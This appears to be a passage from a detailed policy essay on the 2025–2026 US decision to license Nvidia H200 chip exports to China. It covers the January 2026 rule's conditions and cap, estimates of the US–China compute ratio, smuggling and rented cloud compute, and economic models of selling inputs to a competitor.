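Huang's concern extends beyond China. On December 3, 2026, he told senators that the United States is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He often compares AI to a five-layer cake, from energy at the bottom through chips and models to applications at the top. In his view, the controls sacrifice the chip layer to protect the companies that make models.

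Many Chinese models are open, so anyone can download and run them. Huang fears that developers will design these models for Huawei's chips, and that buyers in the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia will then choose Huawei's chips because the models run best on them. Brookings adds that Huawei already sells large numbers of phones and other devices in many of these markets. As AI comes to rely on devices and data centres working together, customers might prefer to buy both from Huawei.

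Patel doubted that selling in China would prevent this. He said that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products there, and Chinese companies still built successful competitors. Huang answered, "We are not a car," and pointed to the x86 and ARM processor families as computing platforms that people find hard to leave. Patel also argued that Huawei's exports would have to compete with much more advanced American chips, because equipment controls hold back Chinese manufacturing. For now, open models do not tie their users to Huawei. Bruegel notes that DeepSeek's models run on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

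Executives at leading American AI companies told Albergotti they feared that Chinese data centres abroad would use H200s to undercut their prices. OpenAI and Anthropic would then lose their customers, while Nvidia would still have its own. Sacks told Hewitt that Chinese values would spread across the world if China built the biggest ecosystem, but a model's answers can convey a country's values much more easily than the chip it runs on can.

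## The case for selling a limited number on conditions

Some analysts would let Nvidia fill some Chinese orders but not all of them. They think the effect of a sale depends on how many chips China gets, how far those chips are behind the best, and what the United States gets in return. Phillips-Robins made this argument a few days after Trump announced the H200 decision. A couple of hundred thousand H200s would help the companies that bought them but would probably leave the United States far ahead in compute, while several million could threaten that lead.

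### Small shipments as leverage

The Commerce Department decides how many chips a licence covers and when it expires, and it can revoke a licence at any time. Phillips-Robins suggests approving chips in small batches. Washington could hold back each batch until Beijing made concessions on another issue, such as trade or its exports of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many electronics.

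The administration had already done something like this in the Middle East. In May 2025 Trump promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates partnerships totaling millions of advanced Nvidia chips. The first approvals took six months and covered only 35,000 chips. According to Phillips-Robins, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly delayed them to make Emirati leaders follow through on promised investments in the United States.

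China is harder to bargain with than the Gulf states, which have no large chip industry of their own. China has one that it wants to protect, so it may be content to wait. Trump also seems to have received nothing for his first concession, the H200. He had won a trade truce from President Xi Jinping in October 2025 without offering any chips, and he allowed H200 sales six weeks later.

Revoking a licence does not affect chips already delivered, so Washington has leverage only while China is waiting for more. One large delivery would use up most of that leverage.

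Each time Washington uses access to chips as a bargaining tool, it also weakens the dependence that supporters of sales hope to create. When the administration halted H20 sales in April 2025, Chinese companies that had built their systems around the chip lost their supply. The Emerging Technology Observatory quotes a commentary from that December in *Economic Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, which argued that looser rules could not repair the damage because companies would keep worrying about the next interruption. A company that expects Washington to cut it off has a good reason to learn to use Huawei's chips.

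### The conditions in the January 2026 rule

The January 2026 rule was a real attempt to sell on conditions. Under the old presumption of denial, officials started from a refusal. Under case-by-case review they weigh each application, provided that the chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out and that the exporter certifies several things. The main conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's text are these:

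- No military, intelligence or weapons user, and no organisation on the Entity List, may take part in the sale or use the chips remotely.
- The buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens its own customers, and the exporter must name any customers in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries who will rent the chips.
- The sale must not delay any American order or take factory capacity from equal or better chips for American users.
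- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States.
- Total exports of a product to China may not exceed 50 percent of the computing power that the same product has supplied to American users since its launch.

The rule still carries a presumption of denial when a Chinese company wants the chips for a data centre in another country. That limits the overseas expansion McGuire fears, at least for data centres that Chinese companies fill with newly licensed chips.

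The laboratory tests also make the 25 percent fee possible. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration taxes the chips as imports. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the exporter sends them to the United States for testing, where they incur the tariff before going on to China. Trump imposed the tariff by proclamation the day after the bureau released the rule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Only the H200 and AMD's MI325X fall under both the rule and the tariff.

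The policy requires only a tariff in return for the chips, so it brings in money but no concession from Beijing. Revenue grows with sales, so the government earns most from the large volumes that Phillips-Robins warns against.

Washington can check a chip's speed in an American laboratory much more easily than it can check who uses the chip in China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argues that the conditions will work only as well as someone can audit them inside China, where the United States has little power. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives several reasons for doubt in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). A buyer can pass chips to someone else or rent them out over the internet. Huawei probably used Sophgo as a front company to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC. The screening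 rules also rely on companies such as Alibaba to turn away military customers, even though Chinese law requires companies to help the armed forces and security services.

CNAS thinks exporters can't honestly meet the supply condition either, because the capacity the H200 shares with Blackwell is already full. TSMC's chief executive had described the company's most advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand, and SK Hynix, which makes about 60 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, had sold out through 2026. Nvidia switched H200 capacity to American customers in early 2026, which supports the objection.

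These criticisms weaken Phillips-Robins' version of the policy less, since it assumes that chips will change hands inside China and that it matters little who the approved buyers are. That version depends mostly on the number of chips sold, which the rule limits through its 50 percent cap. Customs officers and licensing staff can count the chips before they leave the United States.

### How many chips the cap allows

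Analysts express the cap in H200-equivalents, the number of H200s that would supply the same amount of compute. CNAS started from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025. Because the H200 reached customers only in the second quarter of 2024, CNAS assumed that about two million of these were H200s. AMD's sales of the MI325X supplied as much compute as another 97,000. The United States had about 85 percent of the world's AI compute outside China, so CNAS assumed that American users had bought the same share of these chips. The cap then allows half of that amount:

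$$(2{,}000{,}000 + 97{,}000) \times 0.85 \times 0.5 \approx 890{,}000$$

The Institute for Progress reached a similar figure of up to one million chips in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026). CNAS calculates that the total would rise to 2.3 million H200-equivalents if the administration also approved the H100 and every other chip the rule covers.

This is not a small sale by Phillips-Robins' standard. It is more than twice the 390,000 H200-equivalents that CNAS expected Chinese factories to make in 2026, although CNAS warns they could make many more if they solved their memory shortage. It is also nearly as much compute as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

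The limit on H200 sales to China is tied to American sales of the same chip, and it has barely changed because American customers have switched to newer chips. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* points out that the 900,000 figure leaves out future American purchases, though there may be few of those. CNAS observes that American compute has historically tripled every year. If it keeps doing so while China's allowance stays the same, the American lead will widen.

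Licence records suggest that the cap restrained sales. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to export 3.4 million chips and the Commerce Department approved just over 879,000. The approved total is very close to CNAS's estimate of the cap. Some of this match may be coincidence, since the estimate rests on rough figures and the total mixes Nvidia's chips with AMD's.

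The same formula would be much looser for a chip Americans were still buying in large numbers. If the administration extended the rule to Blackwell, Nvidia could sell one more chip to China for every two it sold to American users, so the limit would rise with American demand. The rule also sets no yearly maximum, so China could take its whole allowance at once. The administration can also change the rule or approve exports above the threshold at any time, which is why CNAS calls it a statement of current policy and not a hard constraint.

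### Staying a fixed distance behind

The administration has defended the H200 decision as "strategic obsolescence", according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. The idea resembles Thompson's "sliding scale", under which the chips that China may buy would improve along with America's best. Under Secretary Kessler seemed to have this in mind when he said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology", as quoted by the Bureau of Industry and Security in January, but the rule's limits are fixed.

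The performance gap between one chip generation and the next varies. The B300 does 8-bit arithmetic 2.3 times as fast as the H200, and Rubin does it almost four times as fast as the B300. If Washington now allowed sales of chips one generation behind Rubin, Chinese companies could buy the B300.

China's compute would grow very quickly even if the gap with the United States held steady. Suppose Nvidia releases a new generation every year, each twice as fast as the last, and American companies buy 1.5 times as many chips each year. The compute they buy then triples every year, in line with the growth rate CNAS gives. Suppose also that China is allowed to buy each generation one year late, and only half as many chips as American companies bought when that generation was new. If American companies buy six million H200-equivalents in the first year, they bought two million the year before, so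 China buys one million.

| Year | American purchases (million H200-equivalents) | Chinese purchases (million H200-equivalents) | Ratio | Chinese chips' lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 to 1 | One generation |
| 2 | 18 | 3 | 6 to 1 | One generation |
| 3 | 54 | 9 | 6 to 1 | One generation |
| 4 | 162 | 27 | 6 to 1 | One generation |

China's yearly purchases grow 27-fold in three years, even though its chips stay one generation behind and the ratio never changes. Its purchases reach any given level about 20 months after American purchases do. The example leaves out Huawei's chips and smuggled ones, which would add to China's total.

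Whether this is acceptable depends on the purpose of the controls. It might satisfy someone who cares only about the American lead, because China gets no closer in relative terms, but it would not satisfy someone who fears what Chinese models could do in a cyberattack, because that danger depends on how capable the models are and not just on how they rank against American ones.

A fixed limit avoids this growth, but the administration's objection to fixed limits still applies, which is that once Huawei catches up, selling the permitted chips no longer takes customers from it. Phillips-Robins reports that Huawei expects to match the H200 in late 2027. Phillips-Robins thinks competing for those customers would work best alongside tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, which would also keep Huawei behind for longer.

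### How officials reviewed the licences

Selling in small batches requires officials who are willing to refuse sales or at least delay them, and at first some were. By early February 2026 the State Department was holding up H200 licences for a national security review and pushing for tighter terms, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory.

Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. The approvals that the House committee published all date from December 2025 to May 2026, so within six months the department licensed about as many chips as CNAS thought the cap allowed. The entries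 are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), and few of the chips had reached China by July.

The choice of buyers drew criticism too. The department approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, but the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after they had received their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

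The department has less excuse for clearing New Matrix, a Beijing company, to assemble H200 servers. The New York Times found that the company had an empty office and ties to Wise Road, a blacklisted firm, according to Times of AI's summary of the investigation (2026). Basic checks on the buyer should have caught the empty office, and unlike an audit of who uses the chips, they don't need the Chinese government's cooperation.

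Even the president's approval did not guarantee tighter limits. Trump backed new curbs on Nvidia's sales to China three times, and Lutnick stalled them, according to sources cited in *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, Axios, 2026). Congress has considered taking some of the power for itself. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to advance the AI Overwatch Act (*Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*, Axios, 2026). The bill would let Congress block exports of AI chips to adversaries. It would also ban Blackwell sales to China for two years, so the administration could not raise the limit by a chip generation during that time.

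## How a sale changes each side's compute

Whether 880,000 licensed chips are a lot depends on how much compute China and the United States would have without them. Some analysts count the compute each country adds in a year, and others count everything it has installed. A sale changes the yearly figure by a much larger percentage than the total, so estimates of the same shipment's effect can differ widely.

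### Where "21 to 49 times" comes from

In December 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated how much compute each country would gain from chips produced in 2026. With no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that advantage to 1.2 to 6.7 times.

The method comes from IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report on the B30A that the institute had published six weeks earlier. It expected American chip companies' 2026 production to equal 6.89 million B300s, measured by total processing performance (TPP). American buyers would get 75 percent of this and buyers in partner countries the rest. China's own chips would equal 167,000 B300s. The American advantage is then

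$$\frac{0.75 \times 6.89 \text{ million}}{0.167 \text{ million}} \approx 31$$

TPP fully counts the fast 4-bit mode of Blackwell chips, so the H200 report measured 8-bit arithmetic instead. A B300 is worth five of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips by TPP but only about 3.3 at 8 bits. China's output is therefore worth about 1.5 times as much relative to the B300, and the American advantage falls from 31 times to 21 times.

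The figure of 49 assumes that American developers learn to use the 4-bit mode fully, which would triple the B300's speed. IFP assumed that 70 percent of new American compute could benefit: everything from Nvidia and about half of what Google's chips supply. Total American compute would then grow by a factor of 2.4:

$$0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 1 = 2.4$$

Huawei's chips have no such mode, so China would gain nothing. Multiplying 21 by 2.4 gives about 50, close to the published 49, so the range from 21 to 49 comes from using the same chips in different ways.

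The estimate of China's output is less certain. IFP averaged two forecasts of Huawei's 2026 production, equal to 62,000 and 160,000 B300s, and added 50% for other Chinese chipmakers. The American advantage at 8 bits would be about 37-fold with the lower forecast alone and about 14-fold with the higher one.

Later estimates differ. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of research by Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's total compute output is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. IFP's inputs for those two companies give almost the same ratio at 8-bit precision. China Money Network, however, put China's domestic supply for 2026 at 3.5 million chips. If those chips were as fast as the 910C on average, the American advantage without exports would be only about 5 to 1. That supply figure is consistent with Somala and Bye's estimate only if most of the 3.5 million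 chips are much slower than the 910C.

### Why the export estimates differ so much

To estimate the effect of exports, IFP varied how much China would buy. In the lowest case, China buys 26 percent of the chips Nvidia had planned to make, matching China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. In a middle case, China stockpiles and buys 45 percent of Nvidia's planned chips, much as Chinese companies stockpiled chipmaking equipment in 2024. In the highest case, it buys 45 percent of the American industry's output, including chips from companies such as Google that normally rent theirs out.

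IFP devised these cases for the B30A and then adjusted them for the H200. It assumed that China would spend the same amount but get only 70 percent as much compute, because H200s are worse value for training. It also allowed for up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies and assumed that China would keep smuggling some Blackwell chips, since an H200 can't fully replace one.

The table shows the top and bottom of the range, with compute in millions of B300s running at 8 bits. It leaves out the subsidies and sets smuggling at 4 percent of American production, the share IFP used in its B30A report. The results are close to IFP's.

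| Case | US compute added in 2026 | Chinese compute added in 2026 | Ratio | IFP's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling, 8-bit | 5.17 | 0.25 | 21 | 21 |
| No exports or smuggling, 4-bit | 12.4 | 0.25 | 50 | 49 |
| Lowest sales, spare factory capacity, 8-bit | 5.17 | 1.32 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Lowest sales, spare factory capacity, 4-bit | 12.4 | 1.87 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Highest sales, full factories, 8-bit | 3.33 | 2.70 | 1.2 | 1.2 or 1.3 |

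IFP's summary gives the last figure as 1.2, but the body of its report gives 1.3. One sentence in the body also attributes the 8-bit results to the 4-bit mode, apparently by mistake.

The number of chips sold has the largest effect on the American compute advantage. At 8 bits and with spare factory capacity, going from the lowest sales to the highest cuts the advantage from 3.9 to 1.9. If the factories are full, the highest sales cut it to 1.2, because American buyers lose chips. Full use of the 4-bit mode multiplies the advantage by about 1.7 at both the lowest and highest sales.

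The 1.2 figure therefore describes an extreme case, in which almost half of all American AI chips go to China in a year when factories can't make more. Quoted alone, the range "between 6.7 and 1.2" can make this look like a likely result of the H200 policy. Even the lowest case works out to about two million H200s, far more than the January 2026 rule allows. That rule caps exports of a chip at half its American sales.

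IFP bases its discount for the H200 on the chip's value in training, so a Chinese company that mainly runs models for users would often get more useful compute for its money than IFP estimates.

### Three million H200s

Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire concluded that selling China three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would "at least triple" the computing power that China could add domestically that year. He thought sales of that size were possible and broadly in line with China's old share of Nvidia's revenue. Three million is a little below IFP's middle case, which works out to about 3.5 million H200s.

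His claim is cautious by most estimates of Chinese production. IFP forecasts that China will make the equivalent of about 630,000 H200s in 2026, measured by 8-bit performance, so buying three million more would multiply the compute China adds by almost six. Under CNAS's forecast of 390,000, the increase would be almost ninefold. The sale would at least triple China's additions if Chinese factories made no more than 1.5 million H200-equivalents. If they made 3.5 million chips as fast as the 910C, the sale would roughly double China's additions.

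McGuire and IFP both describe compute added in one year. China also has the chips it bought, made or smuggled in earlier years, so three million H200s would not triple its total compute.

### Full factories and spare chips

A sale always adds to the buyer's compute, but it takes compute from other customers only if they would otherwise have got the chips or the factory capacity. Suppose that the United States would add $U$ units of compute in a year and China would make $D$ units itself. Nvidia then sells China $S$ H200s. If each one costs other customers $c$ units of compute, and American buyers bear 75 percent of the loss, the compute ratio for that year's additions is

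$$\frac{U - 0.75\,c\,S}{D + S}$$

If the chips come from stock that nobody else wants, $c$ is zero. If factories are full, $c$ is at least one, and for an H200 it is probably higher. The H200 has one processor die, while the B300 has two and does about 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic. The silicon for one H200 could therefore have supplied about 1.26 times as much compute in a B300. The HBM in one H200 would supply about 1.33 times as much compute in a B300. For a developer who can use the 4-bit mode, the loss is three times as large.

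The next table sets $c$ at 1.26, the value for factories running at full capacity, and uses IFP's forecasts, which come to 13.1 million H200-equivalents for the United States and 630,000 for China. It leaves out smuggled and rented chips. The smaller sale is about the number of chips the Commerce Department had licensed by May 2026, and the larger one comes from McGuire.

| H200s sold | US-China ratio if the chips are spare | US-China ratio if factories are full | US loss if factories are full |
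|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 to 1 | 21 to 1 | None |
| 880,000 | 8.6 to 1 | 8.1 to 1 | 6 percent |
| 3 million | 3.6 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 22 percent |

Most of the fall in the ratio comes from China's gain, because China starts with so little compute. Scarcity barely changes the result for a sale of 880,000 chips, but it matters more for a sale of three million.

Whether the chips are spare matters much more for American developers and for the world total. If three million H200s are spare, the world gains three million working chips and American companies lose nothing. If factories are full, China gains three million H200-equivalents and everyone else loses about 3.8 million, so the sale leaves the world with less compute at the end of the year. American developers would bear most of the 3.8 million loss, and their share would equal 22 percent of the compute they would otherwise have added.

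### Whether the factories are full

The factories that make advanced AI chips were full for most of 2026. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) found in May that electricity for data centres had usually been the main limit on AI companies' growth in 2024 and 2025, but that chip production had since replaced it. Use of TSMC's 3-nanometre process, the most advanced it was using for AI chips, rose from about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 to around or above 100 percent by the end of that year. TSMC postponed maintenance to keep the machines running and reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity.

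New factories won't add supply quickly, since each takes two to four years to build. TSMC and the big memory makers spent less on expansion in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, despite the AI boom that followed ChatGPT, partly because they had lost money by overbuilding after the pandemic. Customers have already booked all the output of one planned TSMC factory in Arizona, although construction hasn't begun. TSMC's chief executive said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027.

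Memory may stay scarce for longer. CNAS explains that a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary computer memory, so memory makers can't expand HBM production without giving up a lot of other production. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, has said the shortage could last until 2030. The shortage of packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, was easing by comparison, but it was reportedly still one reason analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million.

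Some of these shortages affect the H200 more than others. TSMC makes it with a 4-nanometre process very similar to Blackwell's, while Vera Rubin uses the more crowded 3-nanometre lines. The H200 therefore competes most directly with Blackwell, for processor wafers and for the same type of HBM. But Nvidia's switch from H200s to Vera Rubin in March 2026 suggests that some capacity can move between the lines.

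IFP notes that Nvidia probably earns more from a wafer of Blackwell chips than from a wafer of Hopper chips, so the company is unlikely to give up much Blackwell production to keep its place in China, though it might give up some.

### Chips already made

The roughly 250,000 H200s that Nvidia had made for China by March are the closest thing to a spare supply. Their silicon and memory can't be reused in Blackwell chips, so selling them takes no manufacturing capacity away from newer chips. Other customers might still want them, though. Computing normally gets cheaper as better chips arrive, but CNAS cites market data showing that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more by 2026 than it had several years earlier. If American companies will pay more for the older H100, they would probably take H200s too, and each one sold to China would leave one fewer for them.

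H200s already built would be surplus if the American buyers who could use them were short of electricity rather than chips. Such a company would prefer Blackwell chips, which need less power for the same work. Microsoft named energy as its main concern in late 2025, but by early 2026 OpenAI executives were describing chips as their bottleneck, so this exception applies only to some companies at some times.

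A small sale from existing stock reduces American compute by between zero and one H200 for each chip sold. For sales that need new production, the full-factory case fits better through at least the end of 2026. Exporters selling finished chips that have no American buyer could honestly meet the January rule's supply condition.

### Smuggled chips and weaker cards

Even when Washington refuses a licence, China still has smuggled chips and the chips it makes itself. To estimate smuggling in 2026, IFP started with a CNAS estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Treating them all as H100s, IFP calculated that they made up 4 percent of that year's American production. It then assumed that smugglers would get the same share in 2026, or 276,000 B300s, equivalent to about 700,000 H200s at 8-bit precision. That would be slightly more compute than IFP expected China to make for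 itself.

This assumption reduces the American advantage without legal sales from 31 to 11.7 by TPP, or to 11.2 if factories are full. It also requires smuggling to grow more than sevenfold in two years just because production did, and smugglers might not keep up. But Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, which implies a stock of about 1.2 million H200-equivalents if all are Hopper chips in typical servers. That stock accumulated over several years, but it is large enough to make hundreds of thousands a year believable.

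Counting the weaker chips that Washington has permitted overstates the compute they add. IFP estimated that about 1.46 million H20s would be in use by the end of 2025. Together they do as much 8-bit arithmetic as 220,000 H200s, although they match a larger number of H200s in inference. Chinese companies have also reportedly ordered two million gaming and workstation chips, but that number alone is a poor guide to how much AI work the chips can do together.

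### Rented compute and the November rule

Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres outside China. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian trade report based on *South China Morning Post* coverage, puts the compute they get from foreign clouds at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. An H100 does arithmetic as fast as an H200, so the 2026 figure exceeds the total number of H200s that Washington licensed.

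Rented compute complicates comparisons by country. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, IFP's 75-25 split counts them under America's partners, even though the Chinese company is using them. Adding one million rented and 700,000 smuggled H200-equivalents to the 630,000 that IFP expects China to make gives about 2.3 million. This reduces the American advantage from 21 times to between 5 and 6 times, before Nvidia sells China any H200s. The total is approximate because the rented figure measures capacity in use, while the other two measure additions during the year.

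On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department filed a rule to restrict this access. BIS (2026), the department's export-control bureau, said the rule was meant to ensure that existing limits "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements" in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. It applies wherever the data centre is and includes foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in China. Companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo face the same restriction.

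The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone might divert them. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but their suppliers must report the shipments. These requirements go beyond renting and could also make smuggling harder.

Morrison Foerster says the rule took effect on November 19, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says it takes effect in 90 days. Either way, it came too late to change China's rented compute much in 2026. It could make a large difference in 2027, because the forecast of 2.8 million, published three weeks before the rule, assumed that renting would keep growing. How much of that growth disappears depends on what officials consider "significant" and how many licences they grant.

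The rule also changes how much an H200 sale adds to China's compute. If Chinese companies have 2.3 million H200-equivalents from their own factories, smugglers and foreign clouds, another 880,000 would add about 38 percent. If the rule removed all the compute they rent from foreign clouds, the same sale would add about 66 percent to the remainder. Some of those H200s would replace capacity the companies had lost abroad.

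IFP points out that Chinese customers of American cloud companies might stop renting chips once they can buy their own. China's compute would then grow by less than the amount shipped, and the cloud companies would have less reason to buy chips for those customers.

### From yearly additions to total compute

The yearly ratios make each sale look dramatic because they exclude compute installed earlier. In October 2025 IFP cited an estimate that the United States had five times as much total AI supercomputing capacity as China. This is consistent with the forecast that the United States would add 21 times as much as China in the following year, because the forecast covers only new capacity. If the United States kept adding compute 21 times as fast, its advantage in total compute would move towards 21 times over several years.

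Rough numbers show how quickly. IFP's figures imply that the United States had a stock equal to about four million B300s at the end of 2025. If China had a fifth of that, it had 800,000. Adding IFP's 2026 forecasts, without exports or smuggling, gives

$$\frac{4.0 + 5.17}{0.8 + 0.25} \approx 8.7$$

In an October 2026 essay for the research organization Forethought, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimated that the United States had about nine times China's AI compute. This matches the calculation from IFP's starting figures, which is encouraging because hardly any H200s had reached China by the summer. But the match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out smuggled chips and any that wore out, and IFP's figures are approximate.

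Selling China 880,000 spare H200s during 2026 would have left the United States with about 6.5 times China's total compute at the end of the year, instead of 8.7 times. The American advantage would still have grown from 5 times at the start of the year, but more slowly. Selling three million would have reduced it to about 4.1 times, even though the United States would have added 3.6 times as much compute as China during the year. Repeated sales would have a larger effect because each year's chips would add to those already installed.

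National totals also don't show how much compute each country can bring together in one place. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to study Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimate that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That gap, about 14 to 1, is wider than Parrack's ratio for the two countries. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

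Horinger has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing, enough to run about 220,000 H200s at the server power IFP lists. The chips Washington licensed by May 2026 would fill about four sites of that size.

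## What trade models say about selling an input to a competitor

Shipment figures capture only the direct effect of a sale, while the substitution effect takes years to appear. Since the 1980s, economists have studied similar questions, including when a firm should supply a part or license a technology to a competitor, and what happens when a country refuses to sell weapons. Their models weren't designed for AI chips, but they help show what has to be true for a sale to hold a competitor back.

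### How long a sale leaves the buyer ahead

A simple illustration, which does not come from any published model, combines the two effects. Suppose a rival buys $x$ units of compute once, and its own chipmakers then produce $\kappa x$ units a year less than they otherwise would have. Here $\kappa$ is the crowd-out ratio. After $t$ years, the sale has changed the rival's stock of compute by

$$x - \kappa x t = x(1 - \kappa t)$$

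The change reaches zero in year $1/\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is 0.2, the rival stays ahead for five years, roughly a chip's working life.

A ratio of 0.2 would be large for China today. If it applied to the 880,000 chips that Washington licensed, Chinese factories would make 176,000 fewer H200-equivalents every year, more than a quarter of what the Institute for Progress expects them to make in 2026. Customers already want more chips than these factories can supply.

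Chip retirement makes the later years worse for the rival. If all chips last five years, the imported ones are gone after year five, but the rival still lacks the chips it would otherwise have made in the previous five years. With $\kappa$ at 0.2, that shortfall equals $x$. The sale therefore puts the rival ahead by $x$ at the start and behind by $x$ after year five.

If the state guarantees orders for domestic chipmakers, $\kappa$ falls close to zero. At $\kappa = 0.02$ the formula gives a break-even date of 50 years, but the imports wear out long before then. The rival keeps nearly all its gain for five years and then falls behind by only a tenth of $x$.

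The table shows the change in the rival's compute, in multiples of $x$, and adds a case with steady sales. The year-five figures apply just before the first imports retire.

| Years since sales began | One sale, κ = 0.2 | One sale, κ = 0.02 | Steady sales of x a year, κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.80 | +0.98 | +0.90 |
| 3 | +0.40 | +0.94 | +2.10 |
| 5 | 0 | +0.90 | +2.50 |
| 6 | −1.00 | −0.10 | +1.50 |
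| 8 | −1.00 | −0.10 | −0.50 |

With steady sales, break-even comes later, at seven and a half years, because each new shipment adds chips at once and displaces domestic production only later. Break-even also requires a large domestic industry to displace. By year eight the rival is forgoing $1.6x$ a year of its own production, which is possible only if its factories would otherwise have made at least that much. If they would never have made more than the rival imports, steady sales keep the rival ahead of where it would have been without them for as long as they continue, even if every domestic factory closes.

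The result also depends on how much the early years matter. Suppose the value of having a unit of compute falls at a rate $\rho$ each year, perhaps because the decisive advances in AI may already have happened by the later years. Over all years combined, the sale then helps the rival if $\kappa$ is less than $\rho$, however long the chips last. If $\kappa$ is 0.2 and $\rho$ is 0.3, the forgone chips are worth two-thirds as much as the imported ones.

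Supporters of sales could object that a chipmaker that loses customers falls further behind every year. If the forgone output grows at a rate $g$, the sale helps the rival only if $\kappa$ is less than $\rho - g$. Growth of 20 percent a year would reverse the result of the last example, making the forgone chips worth twice as much as the imported ones. The case for selling is therefore strongest if the forgone output grows quickly and the race is long.

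### Licensing to discourage research

David Sacks hopes that selling older chips will hold Huawei back. *Deterrence by market sharing* (Gallini, 1984) makes a similar argument about technology licences. An established firm that licenses its technology to a potential competitor gives up part of its market, but the competitor then has less reason to develop its own, possibly better, technology.

In a hypothetical example, a competitor can spend 30 on research that has a 50 percent chance of producing a technology worth 100. The expected gain is 50, so the research is worth doing. If the competitor already has a licence worth 50, success would add only 50. The expected gain falls to 25, which is less than the research costs.

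Any licence worth more than 40 would have stopped the research in this example, but one worth 20 would not. The same problem arises with older chips. If the chips Washington allows to be sold are far enough behind the best to be harmless, they may also be too weak to discourage anyone from designing better ones.

Gallini and Winter (1985), in *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation*, find that licensing can save firms from wasteful research spending, but that it can also encourage research when two firms compete. A firm that expects to license its discoveries has another way to profit from them.

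The comparison with China has a more basic weakness. In the licensing example, the firm that receives the technology also gives up its research. But Alibaba would get the H200s while Huawei would do the research, so the sale gives Huawei nothing in return for stopping. The sale can only take away Huawei's customers, and Beijing can replace the lost revenue if it wants the research to continue.

### When a supplier gains by selling to its competitor

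In the late 1980s, Japanese companies controlled about 80 percent of the world semiconductor market. When they restricted exports of DRAM, a common type of memory chip, American computer makers had to cut production and raise prices. Toshiba and NEC, which sold both memory chips and computers, gained in both markets. *Vertical Foreclosure and International Trade Policy* (Spencer and Jones, 1991) uses this case to introduce a model of when such a company would supply a foreign competitor and when it would refuse.

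In the model, a supplier makes an input cheaply and also sells a final product made from it. A competitor in another country sells the same final product and can make the input too, but at a higher cost that normally rises with the quantity it makes. The supplier first sets a price for the input, and then both firms decide how much of the final product to make.

Suppose the supplier has been charging so much that the competitor buys nothing, and it now lowers the price slightly. The competitor replaces $s$ units of its own input with imports. Because its costs have fallen, it also makes $e$ more units of the final product, which need imported inputs as well. The supplier earns a margin of $m_I$ on each input it sells. The competitor's extra output lowers the price of the final product, and each extra unit costs the supplier as much as its own margin there, $m_F$. In this simplified notation,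 selling pays if

$$m_I\,(s + e) > m_F\,e$$

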